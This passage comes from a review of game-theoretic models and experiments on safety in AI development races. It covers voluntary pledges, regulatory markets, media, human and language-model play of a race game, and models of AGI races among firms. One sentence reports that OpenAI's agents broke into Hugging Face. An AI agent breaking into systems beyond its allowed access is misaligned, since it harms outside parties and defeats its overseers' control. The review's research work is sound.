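With s_β = 3, s_α = 1.5 and v = 1.5, the border is at 0.44. But rewarders are rare, because a safe developer that accepts rewards and gives none earns more. They displace unsafe developers and then lose out to ordinary safe ones. Where the risk is low, unsafe developers displace the safe ones in turn, so rewards do not suppress risk-taking. In the dilemma zone, punishment generally works at least as well as rewards, except when rewards are costly to give and very effective. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is, and penalties when it is clearly dangerous.

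### Pledges with penalties for breaking them

A regulator that can't tell which zone a race is in may do harm by punishing all unsafe play. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that break a promise to play safe. Before a race, each developer may offer to pledge safe play, at a small cost. The pledge holds only if both developers agree, and those that decline can play unsafe without penalty.

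Developers follow one of five strategies. They can pledge, keep their word and punish cheats; pledge and keep their word but leave punishment to others; pledge and cheat; decline to pledge and play unsafe; or decline to pledge and play safe anyway. Developers that pledge honestly play unsafe if their rival refuses to pledge.

An unsafe developer that declines to pledge can no longer exploit a careful rival, because the rival then races too. Ignoring small terms, both earn (1 − p_r)v/2, the same as two unsafe developers, while two honest pledgers earn 1/2 each. Honest pledging therefore beats open risk-taking exactly when p_r is above 1 − 1/v, the same condition under which safety is better for the group. The conditional strategy failed because a developer using it lost half a step before learning what its rival was doing. Pledges provide this information before the race starts.

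Cheats remain a danger because a developer that pledges to play safe and then races takes the whole prize. In the simulations of Han and colleagues with v = 1.5, effective punishment keeps cheats out. Unsafe developers that openly decline to pledge prevail at low risk, pledgers that punish prevail at intermediate risk, and developers that play safe without a pledge prevail at high risk. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. The results are similar if an outside institution punishes cheats, whether it slows them by 1 unit of speed or half a unit.

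The model's main weakness is its assumption that a developer learns at once, and without error, when its rival has broken the pledge. With real safety work, a developer might learn this only after the product is out, or never. The race also has only two developers, so the model doesn't show whether a pledge would hold in a larger group.

### Races between unequally connected firms

In the models so far, any developer could race against any other. Real firms differ in how many markets they compete in, so *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places developers on networks where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results barely change. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, developers in a short race play safe over a much wider range of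 risks. The effect is larger when a developer's neighbours also tend to be neighbours of each other.

A likely reason is that a hub's neighbours copy it. With v = 1.5 and p_r = 0.5, an unsafe hub soon faces unsafe imitators and earns about 37 per round in each race, while a safe hub surrounded by safe imitators earns about 50. Safe hubs therefore end up earning more, and more developers copy them.

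The result depends on how developers measure success. The simulations add up a developer's earnings from all its races, so hubs are rich and influential. When the earnings are divided by the number of links, the advantage of unequal networks almost disappears. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* treats the division as a cost of maintaining links. Dividing the earnings also changes which developers are worth copying, since a large firm then looks successful only if it does well in each market.

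Hubs also make good targets for regulators. In the short race, forcing the best-connected developers to play safe sharply reduces unsafe play in the dilemma zone and reduces it more gradually in the innovation zone. In a long race, a single always-safe developer in the largest hub, 0.1 percent of the population, is usually enough to make everyone play safe. This helps when safe play is better for the group, but by the model's measure it does harm when safe play is worse. Without such a developer, unsafe play sometimes persists in long races on unequal networks even where safe play would be better.

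### Paying inspectors

Regulators have to detect unsafe play, and they may not make the effort. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies regulatory markets, a proposal under which governments set safety targets and require AI companies to hire licensed private regulators. In the model, 50 regulators and 50 companies learn by imitation. A high-quality regulator detects unsafe play 60 percent of the time and earns 1 less than a low-quality one, which detects nothing. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. Companies know their regulator's quality before they choose, so they can play safe under a high-quality regulator and unsafe under a low-quality one.

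The government can pay in two ways. A bounty goes only to regulators that catch an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, and the government takes it back from any that let an unsafe company through. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator's profit is:

| | Companies always unsafe | Companies safe only under good regulators |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounty, high quality** | −0.28 | −1 |
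| **Bounty, low quality** | 0 | 0 |
| **Vigilant payment, high quality** | −0.57 | 0.2 |
| **Vigilant payment, low quality** | 0 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good regulator that gets companies to play safe has no one left to catch, so it earns no bounty. It gives up its expensive tools, and the companies go back to playing unsafe. A larger bounty would attract good regulators while companies were reckless, but would not keep them once companies played safe. The vigilant payment rewards a regulator for deterring unsafe play, so in the dilemma zone many regulators, though not all, invest in quality.

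With the payoffs used by Bova and colleagues, a 60 percent detection rate lowers the threshold for safe play at v = 1.5 from 0.78 to about 0.35, close to the 0.33 at which safe play becomes better for the group. This close match results from the chosen parameters. A higher rate would deter unsafe play where it is beneficial in the model, and a lower one would leave part of the dilemma in place. Nobody knows what detection rate real inspectors of advanced AI would reach, and Bova and colleagues say that governments would need their own monitoring to find out.

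In Bova and colleagues' comparison, a government agency that detects unsafe play as well as private regulators do, and never slackens, removes the dilemma zone completely but also punishes companies throughout much of the innovation zone. Private regulators punish less there because they stop investing where they cannot deter anyone. Bova and colleagues give the example of language models that might spread misinformation, assuming an average disaster risk of 50 percent and a fourfold speed advantage. The innovation zone then extends up to a risk of 75 percent, so regulation would mostly hold back progress.

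An even chance of disaster counts as worth taking in this example because the measure of welfare leaves out people outside the companies, and the unsafe companies earn twice as much on average. When Bova and colleagues add harms to outsiders equal to 20 percent of the social benefit of faster AI, regulatory markets do much better. If the harms are large enough, over-regulation stops being an important concern. They add that voluntary pledges cannot replace government targets in that case, because companies making a deal among themselves ignore what others lose.

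### Users and the press

Later models have added the people who use AI. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, let developers and users evolve side by side, with no race and no government. Users decide whether to adopt a product, and can pay for a news source that judges correctly whether a developer is safe with probability q. If adoption is worth b_c to a developer and safety costs it c_c, then against users who follow the news a safe developer earns q × b_c − c_c and an unsafe one earns (1 − q) × b_c. Safety pays when

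(2q − 1) × b_c > c_c

If adoption is worth 4 and safety costs 1, for example, the news must be right more than 62.5 percent of the time. In the simulations, good reporting can sustain safe products, but safety collapses when reports are too unreliable or when reports or safety work cost too much. Once every product is safe, users have a reason to stop paying for news. The same problem undermines the bounty for regulators.

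Here reputation can replace regulation because users notice the harm. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite the May 2024 episode in which Google's AI suggested putting glue on pizza, and Google improved the feature after the story spread. Such a case is very different from a disaster that happens once and is visible only afterwards.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) criticises earlier models for treating users' trust as a single decision to adopt. In its repeated game, trusting a developer means checking on it less often, and companies can shift more and more risk onto users unless institutions punish unsafe developers. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), co-written by Han, concedes that models of AI races have concentrated on winner-takes-all contests and left out users and their reactions. It adds that several AI products may coexist, as open and commercial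 models do, and a developer that comes second would then still have a business.

### If the disaster spreads

Evolutionary race models mostly assume that an unsafe developer endangers only itself. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* defends this assumption on the grounds that the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users, whereas a state is less exposed to accidents with its own nuclear weapons and everyone shares the effects of climate change. But harm can also reach outsiders first, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

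Han and colleagues checked the assumption in their original paper by making a safe developer lose a fraction of its earnings, up to all of them, when its unsafe rival has a disaster. In the short race, the borders of the dilemma zone do not move. They conclude that their results also hold for shared disasters, but this test could hardly have come out otherwise, because a safe developer that faces an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. The test also leaves out the extra danger when both developers are unsafe. If either one's disaster ruined both, and the two risks were independent, an unsafe pair would survive with probability (1 − p_r)² instead of 1 − p_r. At v = 1.5, the dilemma zone would then run from 0.18 to 0.71 instead of from 0.33 to 0.78. Bova and colleagues likewise find a larger dilemma zone when disasters are shared.

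Suppose a developer also loses a sum equal to the prize in a disaster, perhaps because the disaster destroys the rest of its business. If only the unsafe developer bears this loss, safe play prevails above p_r = 0.33 at v = 1.5. If a single disaster imposes the loss on both developers, the threshold is 0.47, because a shared loss deters less than a private one, as in the simple two-developer race. Both thresholds are well below the 0.78 found without the added loss, so a larger loss makes developers more careful in either case.

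The models with a shared disaster, such as those of Fudenberg and Koh and Gan, therefore describe a different incentive and are closer to the catastrophes that worry most people. Han and colleagues' model suits failures such as a recalled product or a ruined reputation, and its term for them, "setback", is the better one.

### How many firms can a population have?

Imitation is a more plausible assumption for hundreds of start-ups choosing among ordinary practices than for the few companies at the frontier of AI. Bova and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that large companies may be more forward-looking and less likely to learn by copying their peers. They defend the method as a first approximation, arguing that companies work on many applications, face great uncertainty about each, and will tend to copy whatever seems to succeed. Some support comes from Fernández Domingos and Han, who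 reproduced people's choices in a laboratory version of the race with a small evolutionary model of four conditional strategies.

The rule for which strategy prevails also changes when the population is small. Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers, and their formula for the upper border assumes a large population. With Z developers, the same payoffs and the same copying rule favour safe play when

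(Z − 2)/2 > (1 − p_r)(Zv + (Z − 2)v/2)

At v = 1.5, the border is 0.78 for 100 developers, 0.85 for five and 0.90 for three. With only two, safe play is favoured only if disaster is certain. A developer that copies success tries to earn more than the others, and in a small group it can do this by making them lose. An unsafe developer always earns more than a single safe rival, even if both would have earned more by playing safe. The dilemma zone is therefore larger for a few imitating firms than the published formula implies.

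These figures concern the number of developers available to copy, and each race still has two. Han and colleagues also model races with more teams. With five teams and v = 1.5, the upper border rises to 0.94, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, while the lower border stays at 0.33.

Firms that reason ahead would behave differently from imitators in only part of the range. In a two-developer race at v = 1.5, with p_r between 0.33 and 0.67, unsafe play is the best choice whatever the other firm does, so forward-looking firms race just as imitators do. Above 0.67, two forward-looking firms that trust each other can both stay safe, although imitators would race until the risk was higher still. Where the two kinds of firm differ, an assurance that the other side will hold back can lead forward-looking firms to play safe, but it has no effect on firms that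 only copy.

Learning by imitation also requires repeated outcomes. Developers in the model copy strategies according to average earnings, which count disasters at their true frequency, whereas real firms see individual outcomes. If unsafe play succeeds nine times in ten, most of the examples firms see are unsafe developers that succeeded, and they may copy them before seeing a failure. If a disaster ends the race for everybody, firms could not learn from it at all.

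## Experiments with people and language models playing the race

Researchers can't rerun the AI industry to test what an evolutionary model predicts about a population of imitators, but they can have people play the race for money. Fernández Domingos and Han did this in 2024 and 2025 with pairs of strangers recruited online. Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced one rival towards "technological supremacy".

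### The rules

In each round, both participants simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant's company 1 step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe play therefore paid 1.4 more in any round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and a tie split the prize.

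The winner then faced a risk of a setback equal to

cap × (unsafe rounds / all rounds)

and a setback wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race, including the prize. Tied players each faced their own risk, and a loser faced none. The cap was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Both participants could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

Players who never change their behaviour earn these averages, according to the formulas that Fernández Domingos and Han give:

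| Cap on setback risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the 10 percent cap, unsafe play is the best reply to both safe and unsafe rivals, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At the higher caps the game is a stag hunt, although at 90 percent, unsafe play is only barely the best reply to an unsafe rival.

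Participants, however, could switch between safe and unsafe play during the race, which makes a player who always plays safe easy to exploit. A rival who plays unsafe for just one round gains a lead of half a step and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent cap, doing so carries a 10 percent risk of a setback but raises the rival's average earnings from 59 units to about 99. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the other player's last move, one opening safe and the other opening unsafe. With these strategies included, always playing safe was not an equilibrium at any cap.

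At 90 percent, the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who is always unsafe, this strategy leaves a player half a step behind with about 17 units, whereas matching the rival from the start would earn 7 on average. Losing on purpose earns more because the loser can't have a setback.

### More danger, little more care

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers the choices 338 participants made from the second round on. They played unsafe 64 percent of the time when the cap was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

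Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They added the 10 percent treatment later, after many participants had played unsafe in the first round, which their original model had not predicted. An updated model predicted a clearer contrast with a low cap, and participants did play unsafe more often at 10 percent.

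That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the treatments ran at different times and drew different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants at the 10 percent cap, 23 percent at the 60 percent cap and 43 percent at the 90 percent cap. In regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the results at the two higher caps do not differ significantly from those at the lowest.

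Risk deterred people weakly at best. Only the winner risked a setback, and a winner who played unsafe as often as the average participant would have had one about 6 percent of the time at the lowest cap, 33 percent at the middle one and 51 percent at the highest. Actual winners faced a higher risk because they played unsafe more often than losers.

Risk compensation cancelled very little of the benefit of lowering the cap from 60 to 10 percent. If people had behaved identically at both caps, the risk would have fallen from 33 to 5.6 percent. Because they played unsafe more often at the lower cap, it fell to 6.4 percent. But participants had no option to wait, so the experiment does not test the harmful cases in Stafford and colleagues' model, which come from states that stop waiting and deploy.

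### Rivals, positions and attitudes

Fernández Domingos and Han wanted to separate three possible causes of unsafe play: the level of risk, a person's attitude to risk, and the state of the race. They set the level of risk through the cap. Before the race, they measured attitude to risk by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. They could observe the state of the race but not set it, because position in the race results from what the players have already done.

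People's attitude to risk did not predict whether they developed unsafely. Those who chose the riskiest gambles were no more likely to do so than those who took the guaranteed sum.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a participant played unsafe. In the simpler version of the main regression, a participant who would otherwise have an even chance of playing unsafe does so about 70 percent of the time after the rival plays unsafe. But the registered analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, gives a much smaller effect that narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying probably comes from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout.

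*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is named for the effect of a player's position in the race, but the evidence for that effect is thinner. After a round in which both players were safe, a player with an otherwise even chance of playing unsafe has about a 43 percent chance when one step ahead and about a 57 percent chance when one step behind. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out each player's first move. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the effect reverses, and leaders are somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. In the regressions that average over all these situations, position has no clear effect.

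Theory gives a strong reason to expect players who are behind to take more risks in this game than players who are ahead. A player who is sure to lose can play unsafe and collect an extra 1.4 units per round with nothing to lose. A leader who is sure to win has much more at stake. In a nine-round race with a 60 percent cap, each unsafe round adds almost 7 percentage points to the leader's risk of losing more than 100 units, an expected loss of about 7 units. The frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model takes risks for a similar reason. Participants did take more risks when they were behind, at least after safe rounds, but the difference was far smaller than the payoffs would justify.

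The effect of race position may be larger than estimated, because habitually unsafe players move faster and so tend to lead. This makes leaders look reckless even if being ahead makes people careful. Giving randomly chosen participants a head start would separate the effect of being ahead from players' habits. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates are associations, and that they examined the rival's behaviour and race position only after their registered hypotheses had failed.

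### How well imitation fits

Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and the two that copy. The model tracks the differences between the three caps, but the fit depends on a great deal of noise, which weakens its apparent support for the idea that players copy success.

*Humans Are More Diverse* reports that when players copy success strongly, the model predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three caps. People played unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The model fits these rates best when the strength of imitation is β = 0.01, which gives a player only a 52.5 percent chance of copying someone who earned 10 units more. A population choosing among the four strategies at random would play unsafe about half the time, so a model with that much noise would come fairly close to the human rates whatever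 drove people's choices.

### Two pounds and a private setback

The prize of 100 units was worth £2, and participants kept a separate £2 fee whatever happened, so a setback cost them only about £2. People may treat such a small loss very differently from the ruin of a company, and the data don't show whether they would be more or less cautious with a company at stake.

The setback also struck only one player. In the evolutionary models, a shared loss deters less than a private one, so a purely selfish participant would have been even less careful if the setback had struck both players. Some people might instead have held back to avoid hurting a stranger. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, although race models were mostly built to study catastrophes that harm everyone.

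Participants couldn't talk, make promises or punish cheating, so they couldn't use the remedies that work best in theory. They were online volunteers, not developers with boards, regulators and reputations. Every participant had a rival, and without a comparison group developing alone, the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. Unsafe play paid more in each round, so some people might have chosen it even without a rival.

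### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, by Fernández Domingos, Han and a group in Ho Chi Minh City, tested language models in the same two-player game. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against copies of themselves, with 60 players per model. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. People chose it 56 percent of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent.

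The models also responded to the cap in different ways. These are the shares of unsafe choices for five of them, with the human figures for comparison:

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

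The Gemini models were more reckless than people but reacted more to danger. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, playing unsafe in nearly every round at the low cap and in almost none at the high one. This strategy earns a pair the most at each cap, but it is easier to achieve against a copy of oneself, and a rival that played unsafe once could have taken the prize from Claude.

The diversity in the paper's title refers to variation within each group. A clustering program sorted all the players by their first five rounds and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the people. Claude Opus 5 showed only two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A simulation that uses copies of one model to represent a whole industry would therefore miss most of the variety among the human players, even if its average matched theirs.

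An average can mislead in another way. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate is almost the same as the human one, but the two come from different behaviour. A statistical model trained to predict each group's next move put 48 percent of its weight on the rival's last move for people, and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figure was 51 percent. (The predictions for people were only slightly better than chance, so most of what moved them is still unexplained.)

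Researchers gave the models one of six descriptions of their company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the taste for gambles made almost no difference. *Humans Are More Diverse* stresses that the gamble and the description aren't equivalent, because the gamble measures a person's disposition while the description works as an order.

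### Three to five players

Only two models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, played the larger races under comparable conditions without added instructions. The companies split each round's income according to speed, as in Han and colleagues' model, and the setback rule stayed the same.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% | 84% |

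Neither rate climbs steadily with the number of players. GPT-5.4-nano was much more reckless here than in the two-player race, but the study had no matched two-player condition, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt. Ten races for each combination of model, cap and group size are too few to settle whether having more players makes a race more dangerous.

The effect of falling behind varied with the model and its instructions. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, as one would expect from the human paper. When instructed to be bold, it played unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last, again probably because unsafe players had taken the lead by being unsafe. Position hardly affected how often GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe.

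### Did the models understand the game?

A model can return a valid move without correctly tracking the state of the race. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of a race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff of a choice 17 percent of the time.

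Qwen's choices also depended on the story used to describe the game. With identical payoffs, it never played unsafe when the race was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time under other stories. Qwen was not one of the seven models in the main comparison, and it is much smaller than the best of them. Its failures show that the test is needed, but not whether Claude Opus 5 or the Gemini models would have passed it.

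### Other simulated races

Cobben, Huang and colleagues tested fifteen models on single decisions instead of a repeated race. For *GT-HARMBENCH* (2026), they generated 1,535 scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks and fitted each to a standard game. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

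Cobben and colleagues classify capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In their scenarios with that structure, the models cooperated 47 percent of the time on average, ranging from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Purely self-interested players would never cooperate. In stag hunts the average was only 57 percent, and some models cooperated less than in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 98 to 70 percent and GPT-5.2 from 59 to 31. Players who weigh the payoffs would be unlikely to behave this way, which suggests that the distinction between the two games, though important in theory, may not predict what these models do. Changes to the games improved outcomes by up to 31 percent, and adding a mediator worked best of those tried.

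*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) gave language models the roles of developer, regulator and user. In theory, users who trust only effective regulators give those regulators a reason to do their job. In the simulations, however, developers and regulators seemed to behave worse with these users than with users who trusted fully. This seems to conflict with game-theoretic models in which wary users keep developers honest, though it may reflect how language models read a prompt more than how regulators behave.

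Role-playing games give players many more options than a choice between safe and unsafe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which players act out possible AI futures. Two of its lessons from four years of play are that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to limiting catastrophic risk. The evidence is the experience of the people who ran the games, not a count of choices under known payoffs, so it can't show how much of the racing came from the incentives and how much from players' expectation that the game would involve a race.

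## How the number of firms changes speed and safety

In the 2016 model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but the language-model experiments did not settle whether having more competitors is more dangerous. Two economic models from 2026 represent the developers as firms with budgets. In both, an industry split among more firms moves faster and takes more risk, but for different reasons.

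### Dividing a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which delays its AGI but lowers the chance that it causes "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm. If the number of firms grows while the industry's total resources stay the same, firms shift resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

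A simplified example with invented numbers reproduces this. Each firm puts a share a of its resources into speed. Its chance of building AGI in any year is proportional to a, and if it finishes first, the chance of doom is a. A safe win gives the winner 100 and the other firms 0, while doom gives every firm −100. The expected payoff from finishing first is therefore 100(1 − a) − 100a = 100 − 200a.

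A firm that adds a little speed finishes first more often, but each of its wins becomes more dangerous. Together these two effects are worth 100 − 400a to it, which is the rate at which a × (100 − 200a) rises with a. Finishing also ends the race, so the firm gives up U, the amount it expects to get if the race goes on. It stops adding speed when

100 − 400a = U

A firm whose expected payoff from the race, U, is zero spends 25 percent of its resources on speed. It spends less if U is positive, because it has something to lose, and more if U is negative.

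Adding firms lowers U, because each firm has a smaller chance of winning the prize but would still suffer the full loss from doom. Suppose the industry would take two years on average to build AGI if it spent everything on speed, and that firms discount the future by 5 percent a year.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of doom | Average wait for AGI | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives |
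|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14 years | 71 |
| 2 | 22% | 9 years | 17 |
| 3 | 25% | 8 years | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 7 years | −13 |

### Racing at a loss

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms expect to gain from AGI when there are few of them. Above a certain number of firms, called the critical market size, the expected value of AGI to each firm is negative, but they race anyway. With five firms, for example, each would be better off if nobody ever built AGI.

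In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that firms keep racing because the others do. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the example, a firm that dropped out of the five-firm race would expect a payoff of about −27 when AGI arrived, worse than the −13 it would expect if it stayed in.

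The critical number of firms in the example is 2 plus the prize divided by the loss from doom. That is three firms when the loss equals the prize, four when the loss is half the prize, and 2.25 when the loss is four times the prize. So the worse firms believe a catastrophe would be, the fewer firms it takes to produce a race that none of them wants.

The model could explain why executives who warn about AI also spend billions on building it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that calls for industry-wide rules need not be selfless, since a common rule relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up. But executives would also warn, race and ask for rules if they simply thought their own firm would be more careful than whoever else might win.

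### More resources for each firm

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The chance that AGI then causes doom falls if there are fewer firms than the critical size and rises if there are more.

In the example, the effect of extra resources also reverses as the number of firms grows. Doubling each firm's resources lowers the chance of doom from 22.1 to 21.4 percent with two firms, does not change it with three, and raises it from 27.3 to 27.8 percent with five. Extra resources bring the end of the race closer, so firms discount it less. With two firms, each expects to gain from that end, so U rises and they take more care to protect it. With five, each expects to lose, so U falls further below zero and each gives up less by gambling on a quick win.

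Limiting each firm's computing power would slow the race in every case, but in an industry with few firms it could make the eventual AGI more dangerous. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as favouring fewer competitors, combined with support for those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and capability work.

The switch is hard to use because nobody can observe the critical size, which in the example depends on how much firms fear doom relative to how much they want the prize. The example also assumes that danger depends on the share of resources that goes to safety. If danger depended on the amount instead, because a given set of tests costs the same for a rich firm and a poor one, extra resources would reduce the chance of doom even at the critical size.

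### Three labs and a common rule

Gan's model is more detailed and uses months and percentages. It covers the takeoff, the period from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab has its own chips, devotes a fixed share of them to research throughout, and serves customers with whatever remains after research and safety work.

Using a capable AI system adds hazard every month, and training a stronger one adds hazard with every step. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers both hazards. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it spends more months at that level. If labs learned nothing about safety while they waited, delay would only add exposure to hazard, and in this model neither racing labs nor a cooperating industry would slow down.

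The scenario assumes that when three labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The model predicts that if a common rule set one research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent. That chance would be about 4 percent if every lab also had to spend 25 percent of its chips on safety.

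The labs achieve this by putting only 0.06 percent of their chips into capability research, compared with 50 percent when racing. They still finish within six years because the stock of chips doubles every six months, so by month 69 each lab has nearly 3,000 times as many as it started with. A rule this strict would be hard to keep for so long. The best rule that delays arrival by at most a year would give a 30-month takeoff and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

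### The hurdle for one more month

To explain the gap between 18 and 69 months, Gan asks how much safety a lab must gain before it accepts another month of delay. Hazard accumulates over the takeoff, and a total of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−H), so a total of 1.39 gives 75 percent. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the total by 0.083 and the probability to about 73 percent. Gan writes the 0.083 reduction as 8.3 percent a month and calls it the value of a month.

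Labs acting together would accept the delay if it saved more than 0.25 percent, their monthly discount rate. A lab acting alone would need a larger saving, for two reasons.

One reason for labs to hurry is the contest for commercial leadership. Each surviving lab keeps a business, and the commercial leader also wins a prize worth three times as much. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning that prize by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 percent of everything the lab expects to have. Discounting raises the value of a month of speed to 2.75 percent. The industry as a whole gains nothing from racing for the prize, because some lab wins it at any speed.

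The second is the hazard externality. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it will not give up a month worth 2.75 percent unless the total hazard falls by three times as much, about 8.3 percent. In general the racing hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A lab slows down until the value of a month has fallen to its hurdle.

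Adding a lab raises the hurdle through both parts. Each lab then counts a smaller fraction of the hazard, and it has one more rival to take the prize from. The formula and Gan's simulations give:

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Chips used for capability research | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

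The model probably overstates the fourth lab's effect. At 95 percent research and 5 percent safety, labs have no chips left for customers. Labs in the model can do this because their payoff leaves out income earned during the takeoff, but real labs need revenue to pay for the chips. The results are also sensitive to how much a head start is worth. If it were worth half as much, three labs would take 29 months, with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

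### The contest against the externality

Removing one of the two forces at a time separates their effects. If a lottery decided who won the prize, three labs would put 0.33 percent of their chips into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. Removing the contest would therefore close 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap in risk.

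If labs kept the contest but counted all the hazard their own research adds, they would put 3.1 percent of their chips into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent. Removing the contest after that would close only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share depends on which force is removed first because the two forces multiply. When labs count only a third of the hazard, every private reason to hurry, including the prize, has triple the weight. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

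This average also depends on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent. Delay then saves less, so the value of a month at racing speed is only 1.7 percent. Discounting and the externality account for 0.75 of that, so the contest accounts for much less. Its average share falls to 44 percent, and the externality becomes the larger cause. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, labs would race at least as hard as the scenario assumes even if speed won them no prize.

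The lower-risk case may be closer to what many experts believe. Gan takes the 25 percent from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent for comparable risks. At those probabilities, making each lab pay for the danger it creates would do more than shrinking the prize.

### When one firm holds back

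In Gan's three-lab scenario, if one lab alone cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that would occur if all three labs followed the same rule.

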